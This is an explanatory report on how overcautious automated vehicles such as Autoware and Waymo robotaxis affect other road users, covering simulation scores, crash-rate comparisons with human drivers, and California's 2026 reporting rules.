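A score of 0 matches the instant reaction and 1 matches the delayed one. Scores below −0.5 are ultra-conservative, those from −0.5 to 0 are conservative, 0 to 1 normal, 1 to 1.5 assertive, and above 1.5 aggressive. If *T*₀ were 2 seconds and *T*₁.₅ were 1 second, a minimum of 1.4 seconds would score about 0.5 (normal), 2.5 seconds would score −0.3 (conservative) and 4 seconds would score −1 (ultra-conservative).

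The reference manoeuvre leaves 4 m between the two road users in most of the tests, but no gap in the cut-in test. If the reference car brakes at a constant rate and only just avoids contact, its time-to-collision falls to zero however early it starts braking, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The reported scores are finite, so the calculation presumably stops slightly before that point. The score still compares drivers with one who ends up almost touching the car in front, so anyone who leaves a comfortable gap is likely to look overcautious.

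The scale for over-braking is strict too. It compares the car's average deceleration *a* with the deceleration that would leave half a metre (*a*₀.₅) and the deceleration that would leave nothing (*a*₀):

$$N_{\text{brake}} = \frac{a_{0.5} - a}{a_{0.5} - a_0}$$

If a car cuts in 10 m ahead and the gap is closing at 3 m/s, the driver behind must brake at 0.450 m/s² to avoid contact, or at 0.474 m/s² to leave half a metre. A driver who brakes at 0.5 m/s², which is still very gentle, scores −1.1 and is therefore labelled ultra-conservative. Any braking above about 0.59 m/s² gets the scale's minimum score of −5, so the raw decelerations are better evidence than the labels.

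Other measures of the same runs give a milder picture:

| Measure, cut-in test | Aggressive | Assertive | Normal | Conservative | Ultra-conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time-to-collision | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 98 |
| Smallest gap, as a share of the starting gap | 3 | 15 | 36 | 34 | 20 |
| Braking compared with what was needed (106 runs) | 1 | 1 | 37 | 16 | 51 |
| Time to regain speed | 0 | 0 | 108 | 0 | 0 |

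The researchers chose the boundaries for the gap measure by their own judgement, so those boundaries may not be right. The gap and time-to-collision measures can also classify the same run in opposite ways. In a related test, another car strayed partly into Autoware's lane from alongside. Of those 108 runs, 71 were ultra-conservative on time-to-collision and 55 were aggressive on the gap, so at least 18 were both.

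(The risk labels are also puzzling. By definition, a high-risk cut-in needs more than 4.41 m/s² of braking, and at least 43 runs had that label. In the braking records, only two runs needed more than 2 m/s². Perhaps the two calculations assume different speeds.)

Autoware clearly overreacts to mild cut-ins. The figure of 91% probably overstates how often.

### Long gaps and needless stops

The car-following test gives stronger evidence of excessive caution because its measures are in seconds and metres. Autoware never followed at less than 5.5 seconds, and its median gap was 8.5 seconds. The researchers treat 0.9 to 2.2 seconds as normal. At 30 km/h, 8.5 seconds is about 71 m. A lane of cars keeping that gap at that speed would carry about 400 cars an hour, compared with about 1,800 at 1.42 seconds, the human highway average that Liu and colleagues cite.

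A single Autoware car would do much less harm, because it drives as fast as the car ahead once the gap between them is steady. But other drivers would probably move into a 70 m gap, and Autoware would then brake for each of them. It also stopped at least 7.4 m behind a stationary car, while human drivers in a queue leave about 1.4 m. Ten cars that queued like Autoware would take up about 55 m more road, which could block the junction behind them.

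Some of the other conservative ratings are less convincing. Autoware was slow to set off behind the leading car in 87% of runs, but its median delay was 2.0 seconds, the upper limit of the normal range. In 140 of 150 runs at a crosswalk, it entered the pedestrian's path at least 2 seconds after the pedestrian had left it. A car that has stopped 8 m back and accelerates at 2 m/s² needs 2.8 seconds to reach that path, so part of the delay is travel time rather than hesitation.

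In simulated city traffic, Autoware obstructed the road twice without a collision. At a roundabout, another car edged in slightly, Autoware tried to plan a new path, and a software error, since fixed by the developers, left it stuck. At a junction, Autoware had a green light to turn left but stopped and blocked the traffic behind it. It had predicted that a car on the cross street would drive on, because its prediction software did not account for that car's red light. In the test with a parked car partly blocking the lane, a system that stopped behind the parked car and never moved again would pass. Liu and colleagues leave congestion outside the scope of their study and recommend separate tests for it.

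### San Francisco's stopped robotaxis

San Francisco has a long public record of driverless cars blocking traffic. In January 2023, the city's transport agency, SFMTA, and two other city bodies objected to Waymo's request to run an unlimited robotaxi service there. Their letter, SFMTA's *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023), describes emergency calls, starting in late May 2022, from people who had seen driverless cars blocking traffic lanes or were stuck behind them. The stops appeared to last from minutes to hours, some through many changes of the traffic lights. Some callers reported other road users driving on a sidewalk to get past.

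*San Francisco pushes back on self driving cars* reports that the city had cited 92 unplanned stops between 29 May and 31 December 2022. By August 2023, almost 600 incidents had been reported since driverless service began, and the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year (City & County of San Francisco, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, 2023). Not all of the fire department's reports concern caution. They include cars that blocked a fire station or an engine's route, but also cars that drove into an emergency scene or nearly hit firefighters.

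These numbers are not rates. Cruise and Waymo did not disclose how many stops there had been, so nobody outside the companies knew the total. SFMTA suspected that the public reported only a fraction of them, since most of the reported stops happened late at night, when few people were about. Most of the 2022 reports involved Cruise, but SFMTA could not tell whether Waymo's cars were better or had driven less. The city was arguing for limits on both companies, which is a reason to read its descriptions with some care, though it was not responsible for the missing data.

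A robotaxi that stops because its software has failed is following a fallback its designers chose, which differs from a nervous driver's caution. Stopping still keeps the collision rate from rising, because a car that blocks a lane for an hour adds no collisions and no miles.

The harm also depends on how busy the street is. Suppose a car completely blocks a lane for ten minutes. On a street with 600 vehicles an hour, 100 vehicles arrive in that time and wait five minutes each on average. That adds up to more than eight hours of waiting, before counting the time the queue takes to clear. On a side street with 30 vehicles an hour, the total is 25 minutes. The length of a stop is therefore a poor measure of obstruction without the traffic volume, and even the two together don't account for the harm of delaying a fire engine.

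Such stops continued after Cruise withdrew. Waymo cars stopped on San Francisco's streets during a large power cut in December 2025 because the traffic signals had gone dark, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo later updated its software for blackouts, and California's new rules require companies to report immobilised cars.

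### Hard braking from the inside

Sudden braking can hurt people inside a car even without a collision. In August 2026, TechCrunch reported on injury records it had obtained from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace-safety regulator. Sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025, including sprains and whiplash, according to a summary of the findings in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026). Transdev, a contractor that employs Waymo test drivers, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from hard braking, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*.

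Some of this braking was warranted. One Waymo car braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work, and the stop may well have been right. But Zoox drivers said that as of July 2026 their test cars still braked hard when the system wrongly detected something on the road. The reports don't give the distance driven, so readers can't calculate an injury rate from them. Test drivers also spend whole shifts in cars with unfinished software, so an ordinary passenger's risk could be much lower.

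A simulation study suggests that the collision rate can reward this sort of driving. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) trained policies with and without limits on acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. They tested them in 10,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings, with the policy driving every car.

| Limits on the car's motion | Cars that collided | Cars that reached their goal |
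|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48% | 98.7% |
| The extremes of human driving | 1.65% | 96.9% |
| Comfortable for a seated passenger | 2.27% | 92.7% |

The two rows with limits show the researchers' own method, which adjusts the available actions at every step. The policy without limits has by far the lowest collision rate, but it exceeded even the looser limits in well over a quarter of its time steps, mostly through lateral jerk. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that such safety figures reflect what the simulator permits more than how well the policy drives. That seems right for swerves that no real car could copy, but the limits are based on comfort, and a real car should be able to exceed them in an emergency. Some of the extra collisions under the limits probably happened because the limits ruled out hard stops that a passenger would gladly have accepted.

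### Who has measured frustration?

Another driver's annoyance differs from both a passenger's discomfort and delay. A car that creeps up to every junction may be comfortable for its passenger but maddening to follow. Two drivers who each lose ten seconds may also react differently if one is behind a car that is letting a child cross and the other is behind a car that has stopped for no reason. Delay can be measured from the vehicles' movements, but measuring frustration requires some evidence about the driver.

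There is very little evidence on drivers around automated cars. Recent studies have mostly asked how the people inside feel. *Beyond Overt Reactions* (2026) put people in a driving simulator whose in-car system behaved unexpectedly, and used three ratings to tell their reactions apart. The researchers expected a surprised person to score high on only the first rating, a confused person on the first two, and a frustrated person on all three. The percentages reported for participants' backgrounds are consistent with a sample of 30. The distinction would also be useful on the road, since a driver behind a car that stops suddenly might be startled or puzzled without being annoyed.

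Cameras may not be able to replace asking drivers how they feel. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) gives its main result in its title. That study also concerned people inside the car, and feeling unsafe is not the same as feeling frustrated, but the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring a driver's mood from their face through a windscreen.

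Other signs are ambiguous too. Microphones at a junction could count honks, but drivers also use the horn as a warning. A raised heart rate could mean anger or fright. Video can show a driver following closely or overtaking, but some people drive like that when calm. Any of these signs would be stronger evidence of frustration if it matched what drivers reported at the time.

A simulator experiment could separate frustration from delay fairly easily. Participants would wait ten seconds behind a car that yields to a visible pedestrian, and ten seconds behind a car that stops for no visible reason. If they rated the second stop as more frustrating, the delay could not explain the difference. Repeating both stops with a longer delay would show how much the lost time matters. The researchers could also label the leading car as automated in half of the runs to test whether people are more or less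 patient with an automated car. There seems to be no such experiment on drivers who follow or meet automated cars, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Is frustration a safety problem?

People who worry about overly cautious automated cars often argue that frustrated drivers tailgate or overtake dangerously. This is plausible, but it requires that the caution frustrates drivers, that the frustration changes how they drive, and that the change causes crashes that would not have happened otherwise.

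San Francisco's record supports only part of this argument. The callers who reported vehicles on a sidewalk had seen a blocked lane lead to dangerous driving. SFMTA also says that unexpected stops can make other drivers change lanes abruptly or veer into bike lanes and crosswalks, but its letter gives no count of these manoeuvres or of crashes that followed. It is also unknown whether the drivers on the sidewalk were angry, since they may have used it only because there was no other way past.

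Excessive caution can also cause crashes when the drivers behind aren't frustrated, because sudden braking can surprise a driver who is following closely. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked for a cat, and several cars behind ran into the Waymo and each other, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*.

If frustration did lead to tailgating, it would make such surprises much worse. Suppose two cars are travelling at 8.3 m/s (30 km/h), the speed used in Autoware's cut-in test. The leader brakes to a stop, and the follower takes 1.5 seconds to react. The table shows how hard the follower must then brake to avoid contact.

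| Follower's gap | Leader brakes at 2 m/s² | Leader brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.42 s (11.8 m) | 2.1 m/s² | 6.8 m/s² |
| 0.5 s (4.2 m) | 4.4 m/s² | Contact before the follower reacts |

Autoware tends to brake at 2 m/s², which is a nuisance for a driver following at an ordinary gap. A tailgater has to brake heavily in response, though still within what a car can do. A hard stop for a false detection is dangerous at either gap, and at the shorter one the follower hits the leader at about 25 km/h. Needless hard braking is therefore a safety problem whether or not it frustrates drivers. The case against mild overcaution depends much more on whether it makes people follow too closely, which could be tested by measuring the gaps that the same drivers leave behind automated cars and behind equally slow human-driven cars.

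## What do robotaxi crash records leave out, and what else is now measured?

Drivers behind a real robotaxi sometimes look away, follow too closely or react late. If the robotaxi often cut in on them or braked for no reason, some of them would hit it, and those crashes would appear in its record. Simulated followers that brake at the next time step would not reveal this problem. Real crash records are therefore better evidence of safety than a simulated collision rate, and robotaxis have now driven far enough for those records to be useful.

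### The case for crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
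| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo (or benchmark) vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The first row corresponds to three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Three is a small count, but if the benchmark is right, the 95% interval for the reduction is still about 85% to 99%.

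Waymo counts these crashes regardless of fault. Many simulation benchmarks don't penalize an ego vehicle that cuts in and gets hit from behind, but Waymo counts that crash in full. It also counts injuries to pedestrians and people in other cars. A policy that relied heavily on other drivers braking would be unlikely to produce these figures.

The record is still too short to compare deaths, so Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes.

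The two airbag rows show that in about five out of six Waymo crashes with a deployed airbag, the airbags deployed only in another vehicle. For the human benchmark, the figure is about one in three. Front airbags usually deploy in a car that runs into something, so this pattern fits Waymo cars being hit more often than they hit others.

### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo gets data on its own crashes from the reports it must send to the federal government. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and official traffic estimates from the counties where it operates, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then has to make the two sets of numbers comparable.

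One step in comparing robotaxis with human drivers is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars' crashes and miles, so 3.3 is the right kind of figure to compare its rate with. Using 1.9 would make the robotaxis look almost twice as bad.

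Federal researchers estimate that people never report 32% of injury crashes to police, so Waymo also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make the correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

The last step is to adjust for location. Busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by how much its own cars drive there. It cannot adjust for time of day in the same way because the traffic estimates are annual averages.

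Waymo's *From the road* (2026) includes a favourable outside opinion from Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan. She thinks the consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions, and that the methods are a serious attempt to deal with the problems of comparison. Waymo chose to publish her comment, but it also publishes the crash lists and mileage, so others can check the calculation.

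### A check by the insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of automated-vehicle crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They did this instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported.

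The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of those because they did not happen on a public road, were not crashes, or happened while a person was driving. They judged that 159 (22%) of the remaining 736 were, or might have been, serious enough to report. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the 159.

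| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

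Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). But Waymo had only two crashes there, compared with the 1.9 expected at the human rate. With one fewer, its rate would have been about half the human one. Two crashes are compatible with rates from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, so the result is almost no evidence of how well Waymo drove in Austin. In Waymo's newer data, which cover 21 million miles in the city, its cars had 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

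A human benchmark can depend heavily on the area it covers. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS puts it at 1.27. Part of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo weights its figure towards the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's own injury crash rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is below both benchmarks and about half the IIHS figure.

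Injury counts also favour Waymo for a reason unrelated to its driving. The Waymo was empty in 31 of its 64 crashes in the IIHS sample, whereas a human-driven car always has someone in it who could get hurt. Empty cars cannot explain the whole result, since they can still injure other people, and airbag deployments fell by as much as injuries did.

The IIHS study's analysis is independent, but it relies on company data. Companies wrote the crash descriptions and redacted parts of many of them, and Waymo supplied its own mileage. Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

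### Crashes that the robotaxi never touched

Suppose a robotaxi cuts in, and the driver behind swerves and hits a third car while the robotaxi drives on undamaged. Only some records of robotaxi crashes would include this one.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report automated-vehicle crashes since 2021. The requirement was mainly meant to find defects, and NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) relies on the agency's legal power to investigate them. According to Teoh and colleagues, the first two versions of the order required companies to report any incident in which the automated vehicle was hit, or to which it contributed or allegedly contributed. Waymo's notes on its latest data still mention reports of crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. The crash in the example could therefore reach the federal database.

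Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes a crash only if something touched the Waymo vehicle, so it leaves out crashes that the vehicle provokes between other road users. Waymo uses this rule because police records do not list an untouched car among the vehicles that crashed. The human benchmark therefore also leaves out crashes that drivers provoke without any contact with their own cars. This makes the comparison consistent, but it doesn't measure whether robotaxis provoke such crashes more or less often than people do.

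Waymo's cars would have had to provoke about 55 more serious crashes than human drivers did, without being touched in any of them, to cancel out Waymo's advantage in such crashes. That seems very unlikely. Leaving these no-contact crashes out of the records matters more for a narrower claim, such as that a robotaxi merges as considerately as a person.

Waymo's answer to a question about cars that stop unexpectedly has the same gap. Waymo points out that its crash count includes collisions in which another vehicle runs into a stopped Waymo. But the count leaves out a crash in which a driver swerves around the stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist.

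Even the federal order depends on somebody connecting the crash to the robotaxi. The robotaxi's sensors may record a collision behind it, but unless someone complains, the company has to decide whether its own car contributed. If the driver behind makes an emergency stop and hits nothing, there is no crash to report.

The federal record also now contains fewer minor crashes. In April 2025, NHTSA amended its reporting order, effective 16 June, to raise the damage threshold closer to the one police use. This makes comparisons with human drivers easier, since Teoh and colleagues had to discard 78% of their sample as too minor, but it also removes the crashes that most resemble near misses.

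### Who created a rear-end crash?

A robotaxi's effect on other drivers is most likely to appear in rear-end crashes. The California State Assembly cites a journal article that found that 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The article's title refers to crashes at intersections, so the share may apply only to those. In the more recent, national IIHS sample, 36% of the 736 crashes were front-to-rear.

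A large share of rear-end crashes does not mean that a car gets hit from behind unusually often. Teoh and colleagues separated the two roles in crashes between two vehicles:

| Role | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate relative to humans (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
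| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |

Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers' cars. These crashes still made up a larger share of Waymo's total (20%, against 11% for human drivers) because its rate of other crashes was lower by an even greater percentage. The interval for the 40% figure, in the second row, just includes no difference, so the reduction may be partly due to chance. Still, these figures are evidence against the idea that Waymo's braking causes many more rear-end crashes than a human driver's would.

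Waymo's newer, larger data set is less favorable on this point. Its cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes with an injury, 48% fewer than the 169 the benchmark predicts. At intersections, the reduction was 96%. Front-to-rear crashes now account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the benchmark's.

Those 88 crashes include both those in which Waymo hit the car in front and those in which it was hit from behind. If they divide in the same proportion as in the IIHS study, Waymo was hit from behind in about 76 of them. Human drivers are in each role about equally often, so the benchmark would predict about 85 such crashes. On that rough estimate, nearly all of the improvement comes from Waymo seldom hitting the car in front. It would still be hit from behind almost as often as a human driver, which would not be surprising, since the driver behind is usually a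 person in either case. The proportion comes from only 15 crashes, not all of which caused injuries, so the true figure could be quite different.

These counts don't record who created the conflict. A robotaxi might be hit from behind while it waits at a red light, after it brakes for a plastic bag, or a second after it cuts in. All three are front-to-rear crashes with the robotaxi as the struck vehicle. Teoh and colleagues judged 53 front-to-rear crashes, across all companies, to be possibly reportable. The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in only three of them, but they considered it the primary contributor, or possibly the primary contributor, in seven. In at least four crashes, therefore, the automated vehicle may have been mainly responsible even though it wasn't the striking vehicle.

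NHTSA also investigated Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, over complaints of inappropriate hard braking that had led to rear-end collisions. A benchmark that leaves out every collision in which the robotaxi is hit from behind would miss these crashes. NHTSA closed the investigation in August 2024, after Cruise issued a software recall.

The share of rear-end crashes would not have revealed the problem either. Among possibly reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS sample, 17% of Cruise's were front-to-rear, compared with 30% of Waymo's. Cruise's share was lower because it had more crashes of other kinds, such as side impacts at junctions. A rate per mile might have revealed more, but IIHS had no mileage data for Cruise.

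### What California now measures

Besides crashes, companies testing automated vehicles in California used to have to report disengagements, which are times when the system switched off because of a failure or a test driver took over for safety. Rules the state adopted on 28 April 2026 replace these reports with others on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that many disengagements were routine or precautionary and revealed little about safety. Companies had made the same argument. It has considerable merit, because a cautious test driver who takes over early produces a higher disengagement rate than a relaxed one.

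The change also loses some information. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. If a policy works as designed but merges too aggressively, and the test driver takes over, there may be no malfunction to report. The old rules could have covered that takeover because they included any takeover needed for safe operation.

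What a company has to report depends on its permit, as California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out:

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | No | Quarterly, for cars that may ask a person to take over |
| Immobilised vehicles | No | Monthly | Quarterly, for cars that need no human driver |
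| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |

A braking event is reportable if the automated system brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, the car loses at least 3 m/s (about 11 km/h), and the posted speed limit is 35 mph or more. A car braking at just over 5 m/s² loses only about 2.5 m/s in half a second, so it has to brake for about 0.6 seconds to meet the second condition. Autoware's usual braking of 2 m/s² would never be reportable.

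For each event, the company must report the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and the closing speed, along with the car's total loss of speed and its hardest braking. California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* lists "No recognized object" as an option, so the reports could reveal braking for things that were not there. They could also help identify braking that was harder than necessary. For example, if the object was 20 m away and the gap was closing at 10 m/s, the car needed to brake at 2.5 m/s² to avoid a collision, provided that the object did not slow down further. Braking at 6 m/s² would have been more than twice as hard as necessary.

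The rule covers how hard the automated car brakes, but the template has no field for the vehicle behind. In the earlier cut-in example, the follower who waits a second has to brake at 9 m/s² for about 0.7 seconds, which would easily count as a braking event if the follower were an automated test vehicle. But the follower is a person, and the ego vehicle that cut in holds a steady speed, so nobody reports the braking it caused.

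The speed-limit cutoff excludes much city driving. The DMV chose it because unexpected braking is more dangerous on faster roads, and because it did not want reports full of harmless stops. But 68% of the crashes in the IIHS sample happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, where no braking event is reportable. Companies also report their total miles without breaking them down by speed limit, so a company that tests mostly on slow streets will report fewer braking events per mile than one that tests on faster streets, even if their cars brake the same way.

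The limitation to testing permits is just as important. All the companies testing in California drove about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo, which has a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the State Assembly. Its commercial service owes no braking reports. (Whether hard braking predicts crashes is a separate problem, and the evidence from human drivers varied widely between places.)

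San Francisco complained that nobody outside the companies knew how often their cars blocked the road, and the reports on immobilised vehicles should provide some of that information. A stop counts if a driverless car in a traffic lane cannot continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. The company must report how long this took, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks. It does not have to estimate how many people were delayed. A car that hesitates for several minutes and then drives on by itself would not count.

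Two other provisions come closer to measuring the effect on other drivers. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees an automated car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to DMV. An unsafe lane change could qualify even if nobody crashed. The number of notices will depend on where officers are, so it cannot be used as a violation rate. After a collision, DMV can ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the crash, including distances, relative speeds and camera footage. This could show whether a robotaxi had just cut in on the car that hit it, but people outside DMV might never see the evidence.

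The table compares how the records treat some of the situations described so far.

| What happens | Federal crash reports | Waymo's comparison with humans | California's reports other than collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robotaxi cuts in and the follower hits it | Yes, if serious enough | Yes, if someone is hurt or an airbag deploys | Only if an officer issues a notice |
| The robotaxi cuts in and the follower swerves into a third car | Yes, if the robotaxi contributed or allegedly did | No | Only if an officer issues a notice |
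| The robotaxi cuts in and the follower makes an emergency stop | No | No | Only if an officer issues a notice |
| The robotaxi brakes hard for nothing and the follower stops in time | No | No | Yes, during testing on faster roads |
| The robotaxi blocks a lane until someone drives it away | No | No | Yes, if it is driverless |

### Roadmanship and drivership

Some researchers have tried to define good driving by more than the crashes in these records. Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues at the RAND Corporation proposed "roadmanship" in *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018). A car shows roadmanship if it avoids creating hazards for others and responds well to hazards others create. It was one of the measures RAND considered for revealing danger before there were enough crashes to analyze.

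Under this standard, a vehicle that cuts in and forces another to make an emergency stop has driven badly even without a collision, while making an emergency stop because of someone else's mistake counts as good driving. Measuring roadmanship therefore requires knowing who created each conflict, which most of the usual indicators do not show.

In 2025, researchers from Waymo and several universities proposed "drivership", which judges drivers by whether they behave as other road users and society can reasonably expect. This includes avoiding dangerous behaviour, such as cutting in on others, and behaviour that is only confusing or obstructive. A car that waits at a green light with a clear road ahead would do badly on drivership, though it might do well on roadmanship because it creates little hazard if the drivers behind are paying attention.

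Measuring drivership would mean comparing what a car did with what people nearby expected, which testers might learn from recordings of ordinary driving or by asking them. These two methods can give different results. On a road where most people speed, drivers may expect a robotaxi to speed too, even though the law forbids it and residents expect it not to. Someone has to decide whose expectations count, and Waymo would be an awkward choice because it helped propose the standard and would be judged by it. Roadmanship avoids some of this difficulty because it depends more on physical danger, but a tester still has to decide how much another driver must brake before a manoeuvre counts as hazardous.
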